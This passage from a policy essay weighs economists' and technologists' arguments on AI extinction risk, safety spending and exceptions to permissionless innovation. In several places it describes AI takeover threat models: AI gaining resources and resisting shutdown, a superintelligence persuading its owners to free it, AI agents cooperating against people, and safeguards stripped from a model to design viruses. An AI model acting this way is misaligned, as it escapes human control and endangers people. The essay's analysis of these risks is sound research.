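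In the April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner's preferred case assumes a curvature of 1.5, growth of 30% a year after a takeover, and a 3% annual discount on future wellbeing. A planner acting for everyone should then accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If only the curvature changes, to 1, the limit rises to 45%.

Much of that gap comes from how they measure wellbeing. They set it to zero at bare subsistence, and their results correspond to people today consuming about 47,000 times that level. On this scale, at a curvature of 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide. AI can therefore add almost nothing, so hardly any risk is worth taking. The same scale implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Replacing their value with Jones's, with nothing else changed, raises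 the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This assumes a curvature of 1, where their implied value of life is closer to Jones's. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the calculation also assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year. People would start on an eighth of today's consumption and return to today's level in about seven years.

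In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025), James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, took an early version of this work as a sign that some people who talk of "pauses" and "guardrails" really want to end AI development. He reported that the acceptable risk was below one in 100,000. In the 2026 revision, limits that low appear only at a curvature of 2.

Growiec and Prettner recommend more safety research rather than a ban. But they conclude that a planner would avoid building such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe, so Pethokoukis's reading is fair. He objects that their conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove, and that slightly different assumptions would lead to different advice. The effect of changing the value of life supports this objection.

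He also thinks they neglect dangers that AI might help to solve, such as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Growiec and Prettner answer in the revision that natural hazards alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years. They consider the threat from these hazards, even combined with nuclear and biological weapons, much smaller than the threat from AI. Their answer is reasonable for extinction, but it does not cover ordinary illness, and the prospect of curing disease raises Jones's cutoffs sharply.

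Pethokoukis also borrows the investor Marc Andreessen's objection that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. But Growiec and Prettner's scenarios require only a powerful system whose objectives compete with human needs, for instance over energy, and that system need not be conscious or hostile.

Pethokoukis does not state an exception for catastrophes. He wants society to "proceed carefully, adjust as needed, and learn continuously", which is close to resilience. He is closer to Jones on spending than his tone suggests, because he thinks the paper can help make the case for spending somewhat more on safety research and that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted.

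### How much to spend on safety

In his second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

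Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. His main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5% to 10% of their income each year to eliminate it.

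Spending may not remove the danger completely, so Jones builds a model with these starting assumptions:

- The chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger arrives at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The life of an average American is worth about 180 years of average consumption.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

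With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the published chapter, Jones kept the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

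The main result in the March 2025 version is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of income as one unit in the model, but he enters the value of a life as 180, its value in single years of consumption.

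Dividing the value of life by ten makes the units match. With that change, optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending reaches Jones's figures of 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP at risks of 5% and 10%, which are ten times the risks in his calculation. The same mismatch in units inflates the averages from the simulations.

Those two risks happen to match the medians in the survey of AI researchers, so someone who trusts the researchers can still reach Jones's conclusion. However, the survey did not ask only about the next ten years, and the researchers' answers are guesses. Tyler Cowen gives no forecast of doom much weight, and James Broughel wants the danger demonstrated first, so neither would base the calculation on such guesses.

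The economist Judith Chevalier was more persuaded. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, wrote that Jones's core message "seems incontrovertible", given experts' forecasts of the arrival of transformative AI and the risk of extinction. She added a qualification: those forecasts justify large spending, but a 1% risk would justify it only if safety work were much more effective than Jones assumed.

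### Whether the money would buy safety

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) make a related argument in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, with more optimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve. They ask whether ordinary American cost-benefit rules would support a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

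They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from these three sources at at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Allowing for survivors and deaths from other causes, they conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

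Shulman and Thornley expect their package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the reduction in these steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, because a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
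3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Given that reduction, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

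Shulman and Thornley can justify spending at a level of risk where the corrected version of Jones's model cannot, because they assume that each dollar reduces the risk more than 20 times as much. Jones supposes that spending a full year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion would lower it by at least a tenth of a point.

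Neither assumption comes from measurement. Jones picked round numbers and varied them. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Much of the package is unrelated to AI, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

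That small share makes the AI part easier to defend. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. A sceptic who thinks AI safety research will probably fail could still give it that much chance of success. Spending $10 billion would also be a large increase, since Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

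Even so, spending could make things worse. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper, observed that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. For example, safety research might make AI systems more reliable and therefore more profitable, which would encourage companies to build stronger ones sooner. In Jones's formula, however, extra spending can only lower the risk or leave it almost unchanged. If some safety work is harmful, the choice of projects to fund matters more than the total spent.

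Chevalier points out that Jones does not say who should pay. Jones does suggest a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as one possible way to fund safety research. Chevalier extends this analysis to each national government spending on behalf of its own citizens. But preventing extinction protects everyone, so a country that counts only the benefit to its own people will spend too little. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that shares the cost.

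### Counting people who do not exist yet

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, deliberately bases his main argument on people alive today. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years their package saves would belong to people already living. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, which is more than the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley leave future people out for political as well as moral reasons. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might pay researchers to abandon any technology that carries a slight danger, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a policy, whereas most people already accept spending money to save their own lives.

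When Jones adds a single future generation, equal in size to the present population, the best amount of spending in his original model rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The addition matters even more once the units match, because at a 1% risk it raises the best amount from zero to about 5% of GDP a year. Someone who doubts the researchers' higher risk estimates can therefore still support large spending on AI safety if they also care about the next generation.

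## Vitalik Buterin and Zvi Mowshowitz: technology optimists who make AI the exception

Vitalik Buterin and Zvi Mowshowitz think society holds back most technologies far too much, but they place AI extinction risk inside the catastrophe exception. Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network, and Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter about AI. Jones and other economists justify spending on AI safety by putting a price on lives. Buterin and Mowshowitz favor stronger measures without relying on such a calculation.

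### Buterin's case for technology, and why AI differs

In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress. Buterin (2023) replied a month later in *My techno-optimism* that he shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed.

Buterin begins with the last century's rise in life expectancy, in which the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed the losses from both world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful. He applies the golden rice objection to medicine, arguing that America's drug regulator is far too conservative and that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy but 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic.

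Buterin makes an exception for AI because he regards it as "a new type of mind" that may overtake people and become the planet's dominant species. He therefore compares it with humans surpassing monkeys and with the origin of life, rather than with the printing press or the aeroplane. He thinks a pandemic or nuclear war would leave islands of civilisation that could rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence "may well leave no survivors".

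Buterin expects hostility because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually help to have more resources and to be safe from interference. The Earth is full of resources, and people might interfere by switching the AI off. Buterin adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a concern for humans that would hold up in unexpected situations.

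Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis, but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and is worth worrying about "at least a little bit". He gives no probability of his own in the essay. He writes that AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance that AI will "literally kill us all" at 5% to 10%. That overstates the result, because the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Published lists of such estimates credit Buterin with 12%, but the figure is hard to interpret because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

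### Speeding up defensive technology

Buterin calls his proposal d/acc, or defensive acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and favour those that work without a powerful central authority. He points to Switzerland, a decentralised country whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours.

Much of the programme concerns pandemics. Buterin wants better air filtering, ultraviolet light that disinfects rooms, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of a new disease appearing. He argues that governments would not need lockdowns or mandates if these were in place. He also wants more secure computers and tools that help people recognise scams and false claims.

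Buterin admits that none of this deals with superintelligence. Cleaner air will not stop an AI that is far more capable than its opponents. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, adds that rapid progress in intelligence itself may favour attackers. Buterin's long-term answer is to merge people with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by running human minds on computers. That would require technology that does not exist and would have to arrive before superintelligence.

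By January 2025, Buterin was proposing direct limits on AI. His *d/acc* (2025) argued for caution about new regulation, then proposed legal liability for harm and a much stronger measure, a "soft pause" button for industrial-scale hardware. According to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, the button would cut the computing power available for AI by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. Bitcoinist reported his warning that superintelligence might be only five years away and that a good outcome was not automatic.

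A worldwide cut of that size is a strong precaution, and he wants the means to impose it in place before anyone has proved the danger.

### Mowshowitz and the dial of progress

Mowshowitz wrote *The Dial of Progress* in June 2023 to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he considers highly intelligent, had made arguments about AI risk that he found bizarrely poor. He theorized that they believed public debate could only turn progress up or down as a whole, like a single dial. Any warning about AI would then also hold back housing, energy and medicine, so people who want progress would have to oppose the warning even if it was partly correct.

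Mowshowitz thinks such a dial partly exists, and he wants it turned up. He wants more homes where people want to live, more solar panels, free movement of goods between American ports, and faster progress in healthcare and science. But he would consider restraint on chemical weapons and on research that makes viruses more dangerous, so AI is not his only exception.

His best argument for narrow exceptions is a thought experiment about Covid. Suppose the virus had a 50% chance of mutating into something that could kill everyone unless the whole world suppressed it. Slightly stricter rules everywhere would hardly help. People would need a bold research programme and real suppression, and a general campaign for more caution might make both harder. Similarly, a society that becomes more cautious about everything can give up a lot without becoming any safer from AI.

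He concedes that if the single dial were all he had, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go" within any practical range, even though he thinks AI may well kill everyone. He argues that a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions, including about AI. His support in 2023 for restricting AI therefore depended on the claim that people can slow one technology without slowing the rest. He found some evidence for that claim in the pandemic, when the rules on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became more sensible as people argued over the details.

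Mowshowitz's reason for singling out AI is close to Buterin's. In a reply to Cowen, he argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any ambitious goal would do best to take control of the future first. He has since become blunter. In *AI #140*, he defended people who want to halt the building of superintelligence but were criticized for not having worked out how to halt it safely. He answered that the alternative was to build it without knowing how to do that safely either. In *AI #161 Part 2*, he complained that OpenAI's leaders speak vaguely of "challenges" when the real issue is a risk that AI kills everyone. By September 2026, he reported in *AI #185* that people were finally saying so openly.

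### Noah Smith's change of mind

The economist Noah Smith shares their enthusiasm for technology but was much less worried about AI. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote that the case for never building superintelligence reminded him of the science-fiction writer Gregory Benford's line "Never do anything for the first time". He argued that people could make similar arguments against synthetic biology, social media or video games, and that even literacy and lower child mortality might end humanity if they led people to have too few children. He asked readers to imagine hunter-gatherers who had rejected farming for fear that it would kill them.

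Smith said he knew of no law of the universe that ruled out a superintelligence killing everyone, and that anyone who wanted to be certain it wouldn't happen should have the police arrest whoever tried to build one. But he thought a species that feared every such possibility would stagnate.

Two months later, Smith's tone was darker. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith 2026) compared living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. When readers asked what had changed his mind, Smith explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the gloom came partly from a bad mood, because his pet rabbit had been ill, and partly from a real change in his views. In 2023, he had argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. He had not foreseen that they would write software and carry out long tasks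 on their own.

Smith now worries most about a person using AI agents to make a virus. In his scenario, a terrorist strips the safeguards from a powerful model and has it design 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal to 90% of those infected, with a long delay before symptoms. The agents then break into automated laboratories and produce the viruses. Smith cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a test of practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Answering such questions falls far short of making a working virus, and Smith says he doesn't know whether his scenario is possible.

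If everyone caught a virus that killed 90% of people, about 800 million would survive. Roughly ten such viruses, each infecting everyone and killing independently of the others, would bring the expected number of survivors below one. A much smaller attack could still end civilisation.

This is why Smith's new probability is hard to compare with his old one. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with Liron Shapira, Smith recalled having put extinction at 0.1% and the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%. He now puts the chance of either at about 10% and expects some survivors, so the tenfold rise is mostly in the chance of collapse. When Shapira suggested 5% for a disaster from which people never recover, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

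Smith also had little basis for the 10%. He told Shapira that he first got 1.5% from AI models, then "badgered" them up to 10% by raising one consideration after another. He also noticed that forecasts by AI specialists clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right.

Smith still considers superintelligence unlikely to kill anyone. He argues that an AI needs people to mine minerals, make chips and build robots, and that by the time it can do without them, it will understand that it is better off coexisting peacefully. Richer and better educated human societies are more peaceful, but that is weak evidence about a machine with different needs. Smith himself compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans, and in that case the settlers came from the richer society.

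Smith now says that a 10% existential risk is "high enough to justify drastic action", though he doesn't know which action. He reaches that conclusion from the size of the risk alone, so his verdict is "no exception used". He has not withdrawn his warning against fearing every invention, but he can now describe how one invention might cause a disaster.

### When the first error is fatal

Buterin and Mowshowitz both argue that AI is an exception to their optimism about technology because trial and error works only if people survive the errors, an agent more capable than humans is unlike a tool, and market prices do not reflect the risk of extinction.

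The first argument is that Wildavsky's own case for trial and error implies an exception for extinction, because people have to survive an error to correct it. Buterin describes the same process when he says that one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version solves it. London had a deadly smog in 1952, and its air is far cleaner now. Countries damaged the ozone layer and then agreed to stop. In both cases people had years to notice the harm, argue about it and repair it.

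A good record is also poor evidence that AI will not cause extinction. Suppose every attempt to build a more powerful AI carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. After 69 attempts, the chance of extinction would be just over 50%. If humanity survived, people would see 69 successes and no failures, just as they would if the technology were harmless.

The best reply is Smith's argument that small disasters usually come before large ones. Americans could buy explosive fertiliser in bulk until Timothy McVeigh used it to blow up a federal building, and then the authorities began monitoring sales. Smith told Shapira that he is reassured when AI agents misbehave, because each incident gives companies and governments a warning before the agents become powerful enough to do worse. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was one such warning. If smaller incidents keep coming before larger ones, society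 can learn from them, and strong precautions in advance would sacrifice benefits for little extra safety.

His other examples are less comforting. People saw what two nuclear weapons did in 1945 and, despite that warning, went on to build about 70,000. Smith believes the arsenals of the early 1980s, when the danger was greatest, could have brought down civilisation, and that countries made deep cuts only later.

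Smith's new fear also undercuts his reply. He used to expect powerful agents to become unreliable and so reveal the danger early. He now thinks they may reliably obey their users for a long time while growing far more capable, and an agent that does what a terrorist asks gives no warning. He adds that policymakers never take drastic action against something that has never happened. If he is right, a society that relies on trial and error will be unprepared for a disaster that no smaller one precedes.

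### Whether competition can restrain AI

Critics can accept the first premise and still deny that AI could make a fatal error on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Tokson was answering, take this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly outpaces human control, and they think planning for what lies beyond the changes they foresee is as futile as predicting computers would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution. If they are right about the speed, people will have time to correct mistakes, but an AI could still gain control gradually as people hand it one decision after another.

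Buterin thinks control would be hard to keep in any case. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He thinks they could talk the child into signing a paper that sets them free, and suspects that a superintelligence could do the same to its owners. The analogy assumes that the AI wants to be free, which is the point in dispute, but instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect it.

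A more distinctive libertarian answer is to have many AIs. People are safe among stronger and cleverer neighbours partly because no neighbour can dominate all the others, and competing AIs might restrain each other similarly. Smith relies on this argument when he considers an AI that starves the population by sabotaging the software in farm machinery. Since no company has a monopoly, people could probably ask a different AI to repair the damage.

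Buterin's experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that such a balance would last. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run more than half of the network, yet one called Prysm reached over 70%. Its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. Buterin expects the problem to be worse with AI, because the leading system could improve itself and pull further ahead, and people would no longer be strong enough to restore the balance.

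One network is weak evidence, and the Prysm case shows that deliberate effort can succeed. But competition also fails if the AIs can cooperate more easily with one another than with people. The agents in the July 2026 break-in worked together in swarms.

### Who pays for extinction, and who decides

The third premise is the most familiar to economists. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion from a new AI system that has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. At Posner's price of $600 trillion for extinction, the expected loss to humanity is $60 billion. The shareholders' expected loss on the company is only $100 million. If there are 1,000 of them and each values his own life at $10 million, the risk to their lives adds $1 million. They will release the system, but society will lose unless other people gain at least $50 billion from it.

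That last condition gives libertarians a good objection. Inventors rarely capture the full value of their inventions, so the market undercounts AI's benefits as well as its risk. If customers gain $100 billion from the system, releasing it was the right decision even at Posner's price. But the objection weakens as the danger grows. At a one in 100 chance of extinction, the expected loss is $6 trillion, while the shareholders still expect to lose only about $10.1 billion.

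Liability, the milder of Buterin's two strategies, can't close this gap by itself, because nobody could sue after extinction. It can make companies pay for smaller disasters, which would help if the same precautions also prevent extinction.

Libertarians also object that governments don't account for the risk of extinction either, and that a state with control over AI would itself be a catastrophe. Buterin agrees with much of this. He notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and that a ruling group of 500 might use similar technology to control a whole country. Dictators have always needed soldiers who would obey them, but robots would remove that need. AI surveillance would leave opponents nowhere to regroup. Buterin fears that such a regime could last forever, which would make it almost as irreversible as extinction.

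He therefore distrusts plans to give one trusted group a monopoly on advanced AI. In nine small online polls, he asked people to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a monopoly held by a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose the delay in every poll. The respondents were people who happened to see his polls, so the results show little about the wider public, but they suggest that fear of concentrated power can lead people with libertarian instincts to support a pause.

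He applied the same reasoning to "Plan C", a recent proposal from the blogger Scott Alexander. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes the plan as one in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin objected that a closed race would make the laboratories distrust each other and leave the decisions to a few people. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he would rather rely on open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

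Open access to AI models adds to the danger that frightens Smith, because anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards, including the angry teenager he imagines ordering a doomsday virus. Buterin's defensive technologies are a partial answer, since clean air and rapid vaccines would protect people from a virus no matter who made it. But these defenses would have to be in place before models could design such a virus.

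His soft pause carries less risk of monopoly than licensing does, because it would reduce everyone's computing power at the same time, so nobody would gain a lead. Governments would still need enough power over the world's data centres to enforce it, and a libertarian has to decide whether that power worries him more than the AI that might be built in them.

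## Adam Thierer: killer robots qualify, superintelligence does not

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and wrote the book *Permissionless Innovation*. Like Buterin and Mowshowitz, he wants society to be bolder about new technology but allows exceptions. Unlike them, he has written down a test for those exceptions. The AI danger he says may need precaution is autonomous weapons, not superintelligence.

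Thierer stated his test for precaution in a 2022 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, praising an essay by the medical writer Gabrielle Bauer on the harms of Covid lockdowns. Bauer had pleaded for caution in proportion to the danger. Thierer agreed and added that proportionality "cuts both ways". He wrote that society should apply at least a light version of the precautionary principle in advance when a threat is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic in nature". He thinks that the vast majority of cases fail this test and that the default for them should be "Innovation Allowed".

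Thierer called his narrow rule an "anti-catastrophe principle". Sunstein's principle of the same name covers potential catastrophes of unknown probability, while Thierer's covers only "the most unambiguously worst-case scenarios". To qualify, a danger must have all four features, which he did not define in the post. The requirement that a danger be "tangible" matters a great deal for AI because it seems to exclude any danger that nobody has yet observed.

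### How he applied the test to AI

Thierer turned to AI in June 2023 with *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He began with lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which could attack people without a human deciding on each attack. His examples include robot soldiers, swarms of drones and mechanical dogs that carry weapons. He wrote that everyone would agree these risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature". He added that avoiding them may require "some degree" of precautionary regulation.

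On the next page he discussed AGI and superintelligence. He wrote that drones and other robotic weapons are "both tangible and trackable", whereas calls for global governance of superintelligence are "a far more open-ended and ambitious challenge".

That comparison is the closest Thierer comes to a verdict on superintelligence, but it is about how hard superintelligence would be to govern, not how dangerous it would be. Thierer also changes the meaning of "tangible" between the two pages, using it first for a risk and then for an object that an inspector can see and count. Something that an inspector can't see or count can still do tangible harm, as Thierer's own example of Stuxnet shows. That computer virus, probably American and Israeli, disabled uranium enrichment facilities in Iran.

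His wording for killer robots also leaves out "immediate", one of the four features he had required in 2022. The omission is probably an accident, because a few lines earlier he calls killer robots one of the "most immediately concerning" kinds of autonomous weapon, and "immediate" returns in the study's closing list of takeaways. If he dropped it on purpose, superintelligence would qualify more easily. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic by definition, so the danger would only have to be tangible.

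Thierer makes a larger change in the takeaways, where he lists the kinds of harm for which precautionary restraints are "most justifiable". He adds "highly probable" harms and direct threats to people's lives to his four features from 2022, and he joins the features with "or" instead of "and". Read literally, the list might justify precaution against a harm with any one of these features, and extinction has at least three. He more likely meant that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm has more of them. On that reading, superintelligence neither passes nor fails. It scores as high as possible on some features and lower on others, and Thierer does not say how to weigh them.

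Thierer also applies the test loosely elsewhere in the study, where he allows that precaution may be necessary against pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. That danger is tangible and immediate, but a legislature could reverse it, and it would be far less catastrophic than extinction. In practice, he seems to give more weight to whether people can already see a danger than to how bad it could become.

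Thierer never writes that superintelligence fails his test. That conclusion is an inference from the contrast with killer robots, his default of permissionless innovation, and his rejection of every strong precaution proposed against superintelligence. The inference is reasonable but less secure than the verdict on killer robots, which he stated explicitly.

Killer robots qualify for the exception, but Thierer still expects a ban on them to fail. He sees some merit in restricting access to key materials, deterring people who might misuse the technology and assessing risks more carefully. He also reports the argument that autonomous weapons could save lives by striking more precisely and replacing land mines and carpet bombing.

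### Reasons about the risk and reasons about the remedy

Thierer gives five main reasons against treating superintelligence as a case for strong global controls. Only two of them concern the danger itself, and only one clearly separates superintelligence from killer robots:

| Thierer's reason | What it concerns | Does it separate superintelligence from killer robots? |
|---|---|---|
| People use "existential" too loosely | The risk | No, because extinction fits his own strict meaning |
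| Advocates inflate threats | The risk | Only if this particular threat is inflated |
| Code is harder to control than weapons | The remedy | Yes |
| Rivals will not comply with bans | The remedy | No, because he says the same about killer robots |
| Global control or mass surveillance could be worse | The remedy | Partly, because policing research would be more intrusive |

Thierer's complaint about language is fair. Some critics call social media an existential threat, and he wants people to keep the word "existential" for dangers to humanity's survival. Otherwise, he argues, the public will stop listening when a real one appears. His definition excludes the complaints about social media, but it still covers the risk described in the 2023 statement on AI extinction.

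Thierer borrows the term "threat inflation" from scholars of foreign policy, who use it for attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would support. To support the charge, he would need such an analysis of superintelligence, and he does not supply one. In a footnote he cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, but he does not discuss Carlsmith's argument. He relies mostly on past alarms, such as Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. No world government appeared, and people survived. This is some evidence that brilliant people overestimate the risk of doom, though people may have survived by luck.

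Thierer argues that slowing AGI means regulating "compute", the computing power behind advanced systems. He contrasts uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, with data and computing power, which are widely available and have endless harmless uses. The code itself, he notes, is only information, and people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. He is right that this makes regulation harder, but it doesn't reduce the danger and may increase it, since a hazard that nobody can track or recall is worse than one that inspectors can count.

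His evidence about rivals is the strongest part of the study. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to build them. More than 30 countries refused to join the 1997 treaty against land mines, including the United States, China and Russia. International inspectors reported in 2023 that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing from a site in Libya. Thierer also cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who warned that the kind of coordination needed usually fails even when the stakes are clearer and the temptation to cheat is weaker.

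However, nearly all of these examples involve weapons, which help whoever secretly keeps them. A superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten its owner too. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, which they never had with land mines. Many governments do not believe it, so Thierer's prediction may still be correct, but the prediction then depends on what governments think of the risk.

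His last reason is that preventive measures could be worse than the risk, but his four-part test does not consider the harm that acting could do. A country that freezes its own capabilities may become vulnerable to one that does not. A worldwide surveillance system would have to watch scientists constantly, because the same research serves good and bad purposes, and it could become an instrument of repression. Buterin also fears a permanent regime of this kind, but he still wants the means to pause AI hardware. Thierer's argument is strong against a global surveillance state but much weaker against a rule that applies only to the largest data centres.

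It matters which of Thierer's reasons concern the remedy, because those reasons can stop applying even if the danger stays the same. His objection about control, for example, would weaken if engineers found a reliable way to verify limits on computing power. Someone who accepts the danger but finds a treaty unworkable should look for a better remedy.

Thierer recommends constant communication between governments, like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, as well as professional standards, narrow export controls and agreements among small groups of countries. He also considers an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though his version would promote voluntary good practice. These measures might reduce the risk, but none of them would stop a developer determined to go ahead.

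### His answer to Nick Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", and this is the argument Thierer most needs to answer. Thierer's case for permissionless innovation rests on trial and error, which he calls "the basis of all societal learning" in his 2022 post, following Wildavsky.

Thierer first replies that Bostrom's premise does not make the precautionary principle the right default. Bostrom concedes that halting technology would require stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He therefore proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, an idea close to Buterin's defensive acceleration.

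Thierer's second reply objects to how Bostrom would enforce this. Bostrom lists five measures: keeping dangerous information from spreading, restricting access to materials, deterring wrongdoers, assessing risks more carefully, and setting up surveillance strong enough to intercept a destructive act. Thierer criticizes the surveillance at length. He asks who would run it and pay for it, doubts that every country would let outsiders watch its laboratories, and predicts that rogue actors would evade it. He also argues that surveillance would defeat Bostrom's own purpose, because scientists who feared for their trade secrets would do less of the research that protects people.

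These are good objections to surveillance, but they do not refute Bostrom's premise. Thierer does not explain how trial and error could work when the first serious error leaves no chance to correct it. He expects people to "muddle through" by identifying risks as they develop, which assumes that the risks will become apparent while there is still time to respond. That may be true of AI, but it is the point in dispute, and he offers no argument for it specific to superintelligence.

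The two men agree more in principle than Thierer's tone suggests. Both reject a general halt but accept precaution in a small class of cases. Thierer's "light version" of the precautionary principle could allow a limited restriction on the most dangerous research if he thought the danger met his test.

### When a slow danger becomes irreversible

Of the test's conditions, immediacy most easily excludes superintelligence, because few people in 2023 expected it within months. But this condition gives odd results for dangers that arrive slowly and cannot be reversed.

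Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 30 years. A spacecraft could deflect it but must reach it 15 years before impact. The spacecraft takes ten years to build and launch so, ignoring travel time, work has to begin within five years. A government that waited until five years before impact would start 20 years too late. Hardly any critic of precaution would object to building the spacecraft, although the harm is 30 years away.

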